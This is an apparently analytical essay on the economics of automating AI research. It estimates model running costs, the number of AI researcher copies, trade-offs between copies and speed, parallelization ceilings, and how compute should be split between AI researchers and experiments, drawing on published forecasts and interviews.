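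Frontier models have also become more expensive to run, which the formula does not account for. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running them rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as models get bigger and reason for longer. If today's frontier model costs three times as much to run as last year's, a model that matches last year's at a thirteenth of the old price is 39 times cheaper than today's. A model ten times cheaper than today's would then be seven or eight months behind the frontier, or about five months behind if the price rises 18-fold a year.

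Other measures of the price trend imply very different lags:

| Source | What the price covers | Yearly fall | Lag of a model ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score, per question | 13× | 11 months |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level | 30× | 8 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token at fixed capability, weighted by use | 3.3× | 23 months |
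| Zhu | Price per token at fixed quality | 1.7× | 54 months |

The second row comes from CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post that uses Artificial Analysis' cost measurements. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) covers prices from February 2024 to October 2026 and finds that they fell about 70% a year. The last row uses the November 2026 version of the index in Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

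Zhu's rate would mean that a model ten times cheaper than today's frontier is no better than the best model of mid-2022, before ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Luna's score shows that this is wrong for the best cheap models. The two slower indices estimate how prices change across the market at a given capability, including many models that are poor value. That suits economic statistics, but a company staffing a research department would pick the best model at each price, so the right measure here is the lowest price for a given score. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI used a similar approach and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, so even 13-fold is an average over very different cases.

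The bigger weakness of the 11-month figure is that the five benchmarks Emberson and Roodman used pose well-defined problems with clear answers. None requires a model to choose a research question, run an experiment for days or notice that a result is wrong. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that companies sometimes train models for the test. Hong and colleagues gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65%.

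Training for the test could inflate the scores of cheap models in particular, since distillation on mathematics problems can raise a small model's mathematics score without improving its judgement elsewhere. Price trends can be sensitive to such effects. In the first version of Zhu's paper, dropping benchmarks whose test questions may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged but moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. On open-ended research, a model ten times cheaper is therefore probably more than 11 months behind, but no one has measured how much more.

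### Cost per finished task

A weaker model often needs more tokens to finish a task, and it fails more often. If a model charges $p$ per token, uses $n$ tokens per attempt and succeeds with probability $s$, the expected cost of one success is

$$\frac{p\,n + c}{s},$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking an attempt. This assumes that the company can keep trying until an attempt passes, and that each attempt has the same chance. The table applies the formula to the output prices above, with invented values for everything else. In the last column, a copy of Fable 5.2 writes 20,000 tokens to check each attempt, which costs $0.80.

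| Model | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success, free checking | Cost per success, checked by Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 100,000 | 80% | $5 | $6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 200,000 | 40% | $5 | $7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 400,000 | 10% | $2 | $10 |

Sonnet's fourfold price advantage disappears if it needs twice the tokens and succeeds half as often. Haiku's 80-fold advantage shrinks to 2.5-fold if checking is free, and becomes a disadvantage if a frontier copy has to read ten attempts for every success. Cheap models therefore do best on work that a program can check, such as making code pass a set of tests.

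Token use varies widely, even within a single model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a human an hour, which costs $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. That tenfold range is larger than the price difference between Fable and Sonnet. According to Quartz (2026), research at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding takes about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. An agent calls the model again after each step, often with a longer context, so extra steps add to the cost of input tokens as well as output tokens.

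The 2026 evidence on whether cost per task has fallen is mixed. CatalystNeuro calculates that a given level of performance costs about a thirtieth as much per task as a year earlier. Zhu could not establish any decline per completed task after adjusting for quality, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. CatalystNeuro follows the falling price of each capability level, while Zhu's panel covers 3,208 models from 86 providers, most of which no well-informed buyer would choose. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold figure is also a cost per question, so it includes the extra tokens that cheap models use on benchmark questions, but not the retries and checking that a long research task would require.

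Spending data can also mislead because the average price paid falls when customers move to weaker models, even if no model gets cheaper. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses pay fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. Over roughly the last month of that period, frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45%, so some of the fall in price reflects this shift. The shift suggests that many businesses find weaker models good enough for part of their work, though ordinary business tasks may be easier to delegate to such models than AI research.

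### Inferring headcount from token volumes

Some estimates of AI headcount start from the number of tokens a company generates instead of the number of copies its chips can hold. Using data up to September 2025, Epoch AI did this for OpenAI and estimated about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The token volume is the less uncertain part. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100–600 billion operations per token, this allows between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by an assumed 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers, which gives 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates produced a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

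Most of the spread comes from deciding how much work counts as one human's. The table shows three conversions for the same company and what each would predict if OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with a model that needs a tenth of the compute per token.

| What counts as one worker | Workers | With a model ten times cheaper per token |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day, from human thinking at 380 words a minute for 8 hours | 80 million | 800 million |
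| 0.8–8 million tokens a day, from GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks | 2.4–24 million | 24–240 million, if it needs no more tokens per task |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rough figure for the human brain | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Epoch AI's central estimate combines the first two rows. The highest figure in the table's middle column is 800 times the lowest, although all of them describe the same chips. If tokens are counted as thoughts, a company can raise its count by switching to the smallest model it can find, even if that model does poor research. If operations are counted as brain activity, the workforce stays the same size even if the smaller model does equally good work. Only the conversion based on finished tasks can reflect a loss of quality, because a weaker model that needed five times as many tokens per task would double the count instead of multiplying it by ten. However,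 this conversion covers only the tasks that the model can complete.

These figures count equivalent human workers, not copies. Nineteen trillion tokens a day would be enough to run about 4.4 million copies around the clock at 50 tokens per second each. Each copy would count as 18 workers by thinking speed, but as between half a worker and five workers by finished tasks. A forecaster who takes a headcount from one of these estimates and then multiplies it by a separate speed advantage over humans would count the same tokens twice.

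## What extra copies and extra speed are assumed to add

The choice between more copies and faster copies depends on how much each adds to research. Forecasters usually assume that making every copy twice as fast helps more than running twice as many. One hundred copies at double speed do as much thinking in a day as 200 at ordinary speed, but only half as many copies need to coordinate.

Extra copies lose some of their value to duplicated work. Copies that start at the same time can't use one another's results, so several may try the same idea. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel made faster progress than one, but they wrote 120 papers to reach 79.8% accuracy, while the single laboratory reached 78.2% with 40 papers. Larger teams also spend more effort dividing tasks, reading one another's findings and merging code.

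Some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a project has ten steps that each take a day of thought and depend on the step before, it takes ten days with one copy or with a thousand, but five days if the copies think twice as fast. Extra speed only shortens the thinking, though, so a training run that takes a day still takes a day.

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper turns this into a formula. With quality and experiment compute held fixed, $N$ copies working at speed $s$ produce progress at a pace proportional to

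$$\left(N^{\lambda}\,s\right)^{\alpha} = N^{\lambda\alpha}\,s^{\alpha}.$$

The parallel penalty λ applies only to the number of copies. The labour share α applies to both copies and speed, because a shortage of experiments limits the gains from either. At the paper's median values, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the pace is proportional to $N^{0.3}s^{0.5}$. Doubling the copies raises the pace by 23%, and doubling their speed raises it by 41%. A company would need 3.2 times as many copies to match a doubling of speed.

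### Thirty times the copies at thirty times the speed

Davidson and Houlden apply the formula to a benchmark they call ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". In this benchmark, 30 equally capable AI copies replace each human researcher, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much cognitive labour. The extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8, and the extra speed by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together they make software improve about 15 times as fast.

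The paper calculates only this case, but the same exponents give very different results if the 900-fold labour takes another form:

| Copies per human replaced | Speed of each copy | Gain from copies | Gain from speed | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1× | 7.7 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 90 | 10× | 3.9 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 30 | 30× | 2.8 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 9 | 100× | 1.9 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | 900× | 1 | 30 | 30 |

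If a forecaster knows only that AI will supply 900 times as much labour, the speedup could therefore be anywhere from about 8 to 30. This affects estimates that start from a company's total tokens, because the same total could come from any row.

The paper isn't fully consistent about which inputs the penalty covers. In the growth equation used for its simulations, λ applies to all research input, including speed, which gives 7.7 for every row of the table. The two versions can be reconciled if the simulations measure all labour in parallel-copy equivalents, but then doubling speed must count as multiplying the number of copies by 3.2, not by 2. Applying the penalty only to copies makes more sense for this calculation, because a researcher who thinks faster doesn't interfere with anyone else's work.

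Davidson and Houlden compare the figure of 15 with survey estimates. Five AI researchers they cite gave answers implying a 10-fold software speedup when asked about the total, and a 28-fold speedup when asked about each source of acceleration separately. A calculation based on the AI 2027 project's interviews gave 21. For their simulations, Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

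### The best mix of copies and speed

Multiplying speed takes more hardware than multiplying the number of copies by the same factor, though the table above treats the two as equal. On the 1,000 inference chips projected in Dean's forecast, making each copy 30 times as fast reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440. Combining Dean's hardware figures with Davidson and Houlden's exponents, which neither forecast does, gives a rough estimate of the best mix of copies and speed.

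| Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second per copy | Pace of research, slow extreme = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 45 | 1 |
| 75,000 | 230 | 1.33 |
| 30,000 | 576 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 0.88 |

The second row, Dean's choice for early 2027 scaled down from 4,000 chips, beats both extremes. At the fast extreme, the extra speed multiplies the pace by 5.5, but having 1/440 as many copies multiplies it by 0.16, so the company is slightly worse off than with the slowest copies.

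The third row is the best possible mix if ten chips share each set of weights and nothing but memory limits their speed. In each step, a chip reads its share of the weights, $w$, and the caches of $n$ copies, each of size $K$. Speed is then proportional to $1/(w + nK)$, and the company wants the $n$ that maximises

$$\frac{n^{\lambda}}{w + nK}.$$

The maximum comes where $nK/(w+nK) = \lambda$, which means the chips spend a fraction λ of their reading time on caches and the rest on weights. On Dean's assumptions, $w$ is 500 gigabytes and $K$ is 25 gigabytes, so the best number is 30 copies per chip.

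The score is quite flat near its peak. With no delays, the chips could run the 75,000 copies in the second row at about 300 tokens per second instead of Dean's 230. That would score 1.53, within 5% of the best mix. Being off by a factor of two or three in the number of copies therefore lowers the score only slightly, as long as the company avoids the extremes.

Delays between chips and the limit on arithmetic move the best mix towards more copies. If the delays match those of Nvidia's H100, speculative decoding doubles speed, and chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic rate, the best mix is about 63,000 copies at 210 tokens per second, which is close to Dean's choice.

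Current prices and benchmarks also suggest that large increases in speed don't raise the pace of research. Fable 5.2's fast mode gives 2.5 times the speed but a fifth as many copies, which multiplies the pace by 0.98. At the price Anthropic charged for its first fast mode in February 2026, the same gain in speed would have multiplied the pace by 0.70. On the B300 chips that SemiAnalysis tested, going from 30 to 50 tokens per second raises the pace by about 5%, while going from 30 to 200 cuts it by 40%.

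All of these scores overstate the benefit of speed, because they assume that a copy that writes twice as fast also works twice as fast. In the earlier example of a copy that pauses for one second after every 300 tokens, writing 30 times as fast made it only about 6 times as fast overall. Accounting for those pauses lowers the score of the fast extreme in the table from 0.88 to about 0.4.

### Where the exponents come from

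The labour share α applies to both copies and speed, so it cancels out when comparing them, and the best mix depends on λ. In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden write that they are "not aware of good evidence" about the value of λ, and refer readers to the notes on the same parameter in Davidson's earlier takeoff model.

Past growth rates alone don't reveal λ. Economists can observe how fast the number of researchers grew and how fast technology improved. If technology improved more slowly than the workforce grew, researchers may have been getting in each other's way, or good ideas may have been running out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about estimates for the whole economy, where the steady growth rate of technology equals $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of researchers, so doubling both λ and β leaves the prediction unchanged.

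In AI research, too, the history of software progress gives an estimate of $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$, the returns to software research, but not of λ separately. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 fits λ = 0.6 with β = 0.25 and λ = 0.3 with β = 0.125 equally well. For a company that suddenly had 30 times as many researchers, the first pair of values predicts a 2.8-fold speedup from the extra copies, and the second predicts a 1.7-fold speedup.

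This is also why λ makes little difference in Davidson and Houlden's simulations. They draw the initial speedup from its own distribution and hold $r$ fixed while varying the product λα from 0.15 to 0.6. Over that range, with $r$ at 1.2, each doubling of software makes the next one 2% to 7% faster. Uncertainty about λ matters much more for the initial jump in headcount than for the feedback that follows.

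Direct estimates from other fields vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates of how much new knowledge extra research resources produce, and found an average exponent of about 0.2. It also found signs of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research by labour. For a single field of software, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of around 0.4, taken from work by Erdil and colleagues on the chess program Stockfish.

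GATE then multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14, because its inputs are in dollars and extra research spending doesn't increase human labour proportionally. A forecaster who counts AI copies shouldn't use 0.14, because twice as many chips run about twice as many copies and the 0.35 discount doesn't apply.

The table shows what each value would imply for ASARA and for Dean's chips, using the simple memory model and α = 0.5.

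| λ | Source of the value | Gain from 30× copies | ASARA speedup | Best mix on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average | 1.4 | 7.7 | 5,000 copies at 1,150 tokens/s |
| 0.4 | *GATE*, from Stockfish | 2.0 | 11 | 13,000 copies at 860 tokens/s |
| 0.6 | Forethought, median | 2.8 | 15 | 30,000 copies at 580 tokens/s |
| 1 | No penalty | 5.5 | 30 | As many copies as fit |

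An economy-wide average for λ is probably too low for one company's AI workforce, because copies inside one company can read everything the others have done, while rival firms hide their work from each other and often solve the same problem separately. But it's hard to say how much higher λ should be, and 0.6 has no better empirical support than 0.4 or 0.8.

The value of α is also an assumption. It is set at 0.5, meaning that cognitive labour accounts for half of software progress, and it affects the total speedup more than λ does. With λ at 0.6, lowering α to 0.3 cuts the ASARA speedup from 15 to 5. Some evidence supports a higher value. Researchers interviewed by the AI 2027 project thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, that answer implies an α of about 0.78 and an ASARA speedup of about 70.

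That figure is much too large an extrapolation from the interviews. A researcher who can imagine coping with a tenth of the compute hasn't said anything about a workforce with 900 times the labour and no extra compute. If experiments become indispensable with that much labour, no single value of α describes both situations.

### A company with fifty times less time

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland try to get around the lack of data by asking about a slowdown, which people may find easier to imagine. Their essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies:

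| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Typical mix at a frontier AI company that hired quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

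NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, with 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a human. SlowCorp has less labour than NormalCorp, by a margin similar to AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp. All three have the same total compute, so the comparison isolates the effect of labour.

The authors guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that if losing that much labour makes a company ten times slower, gaining as much should make it at least about ten times faster. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times faster. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would barely speed up has to explain what is special about the amount of labour companies have today.

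Davidson and Houlden's exponents give similar numbers. If quality is ignored, SlowCorp is about 11 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is about 23 times faster. Both sets of numbers rest on the judgement of people who discuss these questions with each other, so the similarity isn't independent confirmation.

Greenblatt and Lifland concede that the two steps might differ in several ways. Crowding gets worse as a workforce grows, so they make SlowCorp's staff only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. They note that this amounts to a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With those values, each change in headcount has about the same effect as a threefold change in speed. If α is 0.5, AutomatedCorp would then be about 13 times faster, and better researchers would have to account for the rest of the 20-fold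 speedup.

A week may also be an unusually bad length for a project, because people need time to get started. The authors suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. The change in quality is also asymmetric. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps its best and raises everyone else to their level, which may matter less than SlowCorp's loss.

The last concession is that NormalCorp has presumably settled on a sensible ratio of labour to compute, while both of the other companies are far from it. Starting from a sensible ratio, cutting an input can hurt output much more than increasing it helps. A wheat farm would lose most of its harvest if it lost 99% of its water, but would hardly grow more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference, because the compute used for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude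 since 2012 without either input becoming useless.

A commenter on the essay replies that the field had years to adapt to that growth. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but none of the automated tools that a world with so few researchers would have developed. Much of its imagined slowness therefore comes from using methods designed for a different company, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't gain anything from the opposite mismatch. This objection is persuasive because it explains why SlowCorp sounds so hopeless without implying a large speedup for AutomatedCorp.

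Another commenter expects 10 times to be more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answers that even a λ of 0.4, about the harshest penalty Greenblatt had heard of, would make 50 times as many workers equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed, on top of the 50-fold gain in actual speed. Sequeira and Neves' average of 0.2 is harsher still. It would make the extra workers equivalent to only a twofold gain in speed, but the direct gain would be unchanged. AutomatedCorp's advantage comes mostly from speed, so it would remain under almost any assumption about crowding.

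### A ceiling on useful copies

Greenblatt and Lifland's λ falls as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests why this might happen. A growing population of AI researchers could take on the easily divided tasks first, leaving those that are harder to divide. If λ stays constant, adding copies always speeds up research further. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, ten billion times as many copies would make research a thousand times faster, so two years of progress would take less than a day.

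Trammell (2026), in the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use at any given time. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots within ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

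In Trammell's model, *parallelization technology* sets this limit. The term covers whatever lets people or AI systems divide work, carry it out at the same time and put the results together. Software for managing teams of agents is one example, and a simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once is another. If $R$ is the research input a company has and $P$ is the amount its parallelization technology can handle, then

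$$\text{effective research input} = \min(R,\ P).$$

The usual models apply up to the ceiling, beyond which another copy adds nothing. Suppose, for illustration only, that the ceiling in the ASARA case were 10 copies per human replaced. The other 20 copies would be useless, and the speedup would be 11 instead of 15. The company would do better to use the chips running those 20 copies to run the first 10 faster.

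A fixed ceiling would soon stop progress from accelerating, but research can also raise the ceiling by improving parallelization technology. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research input, the standard forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technology that the research improves, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

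Forecasters can't tell from past growth rates which case applies. Trammell thinks human research has mostly been short of researchers rather than of ways to organise them, so the ceiling would have had little effect on the data. A high $r$ is still necessary for software progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, but in this model it is no longer sufficient.

The serial depth of experiments and the need for coordination keep the ceiling finite. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so a company with more chips can start more runs but can't finish each one sooner. Faster copies don't help with this either. In coordination, AI has large advantages over people, because new copies start with the same weights and context and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to raise the ceiling substantially, but only once,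 when AI takes over from humans. If the number of copies keeps growing, it could still reach the new ceiling.

Copies that share a log may also fail to use it well. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which several agents rewrote a program while sharing notes and a record of attempts. Two of them started from the same version and chose the same next feature. One submitted it two minutes after the other and got the same score. It had duplicated the work because it read the log only at the start of its session. Software that assigns tasks in advance could prevent that particular mistake.

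The tendency to choose the same feature in the first place would be harder to fix. Copies of one model have the same biases, so they tend to favour the same ideas and overlook the same errors. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr". In a workforce of such similar researchers, λ would be low even if they communicated perfectly. Trammell expects developers to solve this eventually, since they can alter a neural network far more easily than a human brain, and training could make AI teams more varied than human ones. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp has already overcome the problem.

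Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined task for a fixed time. The task could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. If every doubling of the group added the same percentage to progress, a constant λ would describe the results well. If the gains shrank towards nothing, the ceiling would be the group size at which they did so. The fixed time limit helps separate the effect of crowding from the gradual exhaustion of good ideas, which historical data mixes together.

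Trammell's underlying paper suggests a second test, which is to study the improvements that people have already made to NanoGPT's training. Many researchers could have found these at the same time if most of them work independently, but probably had to find them in sequence if they only work in combination. Neither test would show how fast the ceiling can rise, so Trammell also wants to repeat the first with better coordination tools and see how much the largest useful group grows.

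## Why experiments compete with researchers for compute

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips that could run experiments instead, so choosing the size of the workforce also means choosing how to divide compute. A company can give too much to either side. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that slow growth in either experiment compute or inference compute, which runs the researchers, could hold research back. Few models include this choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, covers only inference compute and leaves the split with experiments to future work.

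### The best split

Suppose a company has $T$ chips for research and uses $I$ of them to run researchers and $C$ to run experiments. It should move chips towards researchers for as long as the last chip adds more to the pace of research, $P$, there than it would in experiments. At the best split the two gains are equal:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial I} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial C}, \qquad I + C = T.$$

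Davidson and Houlden's model is a Cobb–Douglas one, meaning that it multiplies powers of the two inputs. With speed and quality fixed, and the parallel penalty λ applied only to copies, the pace is proportional to $I^{\lambda\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$. The condition then gives

$$\frac{I}{T} = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\lambda\alpha + 1 - \alpha}.$$

At the median values of α and λ, researchers should get 38% of the chips. If the penalty also applies to experiments, λ cancels out and their best share is α, or 50%.

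Dean expects researchers to get a much smaller share. The forecast allocates 6% of compute to running researchers and 35% to experiments in late 2027, so researchers get 15% of the two combined. Dean keeps the allocation for researchers at 6% because a larger one would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too few experiments. Dean calls the split a best guess, and the forecast doesn't derive it from a model.

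Whether 15% is too low depends on how much scarce compute slows research, and estimates of this differ. The earlier estimate of 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute comes from a poll of six AI safety researchers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), another AI 2027 supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that research at frontier companies needs more compute, so they assume a 60% slowdown there. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the exponent on compute at about two thirds. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, who guessed that ten times more compute would make the Gemini program about five times faster.

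The table converts each of these into a labour share and a best split, with λ at 0.6.

| Basis | Implied α | Best share for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of six safety researchers | 0.78 | 68% |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure | 0.60 | 48% |
| Davidson and Houlden's median | 0.50 | 38% |
| Compute exponent of two thirds | 0.33 | 23% |
| Douglas's guess about Gemini | 0.30 | 21% |
| Dean's split, if it is the best one | 0.22 | 15% |

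Douglas may have been thinking of compute for training as well as for experiments, in which case the true α is higher than 0.30.

The split affects the pace of research less than it affects the number of copies. If α is 0.5, a company that follows Dean's split has only 39% as many copies as it would under the best split, but its research is 12% slower. The loss becomes serious only if Dean is badly wrong about α. If α is 0.78, research is 39% slower than under the best split.

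### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

In a Cobb–Douglas model, the best split of compute stays the same however good the AI researchers become. In Dean's split, however, the researchers' share of the combined compute falls from 30% in early 2027 to 15% by the end of the year, while they improve enormously. This shift implies something about the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker.

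Economists usually model this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$F = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so a company with enough researchers can manage with few experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the whole effort. Cobb–Douglas is the case in between, where σ is 1 and ρ is 0.

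If a chip's worth of researchers supplies $q$ units of labour, the best ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips is proportional to $q^{\sigma-1}$. When labour and experiments are complements (σ < 1), researchers should get a smaller share of the compute as $q$ rises. Dean's ratio falls by 60% during 2027. That fall would be optimal if $q$ rose a hundredfold over the same period and σ were about 0.8.

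Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from PitchBook, training compute and chip rental prices from Epoch AI, and wages from financial statements where they could, filling the gaps from job postings and salary websites. Their only source for research compute was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year.

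In their baseline specification, research compute per employee rose more than proportionally as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies nevertheless devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that labour can't replace experiments. The estimated σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

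The two results differ because they treat opposite price changes as the relevant one. Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the answer if the baseline were right. It did, which counts against the baseline, but the alternative has a worse problem because they set research compute to a third of training compute throughout. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, so once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate near zero therefore contains no information about how companies changed the number of experiments they ran.

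The baseline estimate isn't robust either. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call the second result qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 makes labour and compute weak complements. These data rule out very little. The estimates also assume all employees are equally good, so they can't show whether better researchers would need fewer experiments.

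### How low is the ceiling?

When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, adding researchers can speed up progress only up to a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, calculates this ceiling for different values of ρ, giving labour and compute equal weight. The last column of the table below adds the result of each value for the ASARA benchmark, in which 30 copies running at 30 times human speed replace each researcher.

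| ρ | σ | Maximum speedup | ASARA speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 11 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 4.3 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |

Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds roughly to the fourth row. Davidson argues that such figures are a poor guide to AI research and that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. Studies of manufacturing typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while full automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might do this in days.

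Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so experimental capacity can grow even if the number of chips is fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and those need more compute as the frontier advances. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

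This reply is strong evidence against a σ near zero, but it doesn't show that small experiments will be enough in future. That depends on whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones, which Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies as a key point of disagreement in the debate.

Davidson treats one of the most subjective arguments as one of the most important. Davidson finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible, given everything that unlimited researchers could do to improve experiments, and concludes that ρ must be above about −0.3. Someone who finds such a low maximum plausible has no reason to accept this bound on ρ.

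The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. The six safety researchers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll thought ten times the compute would make them only 18% faster. A CES function that fits both this answer and the 40% slowdown has a σ of about 0.64, which makes the inputs stronger complements than in manufacturing, but its ceiling is 39 because compute has a weight of only 0.12. Six answers are too few to estimate these numbers precisely, but they show that complementarity alone doesn't imply a low ceiling.

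Davidson concludes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference in the early stages, when AI has multiplied labour by 10 to 1,000. But the difference is already considerable for sizing a workforce, since ASARA falls within that range of labour increases and its speedup is half as large at −0.2 as at 0. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns more generally that these models may not hold at all for extremely large amounts of labour.

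### What five AI researchers expected

Interviews are another way to estimate how much experiments limit research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described an early version of the ASARA scenario, in which compute for experiments and training grew at its usual rate. Each researcher first considered one of their own past projects, then estimated how long the company would need to make several years' worth of normal progress.

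Their estimates of the overall pace ranged from about 2 to 20 times normal. The most cautious expected three years of progress in two, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

The interviewers also asked about separate ways to get more from the same compute, such as eliminating bugs, designing experiments better, running them at smaller scale and setting better priorities. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's answers together and found an average of 14, compared with about 5 for the direct estimates. They then doubled the direct figure, because software accounts for only about half of AI progress and more researchers wouldn't speed up the other half. The software speedups of 10 and 28 that Davidson and Houlden cite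 appear to come from these estimates.

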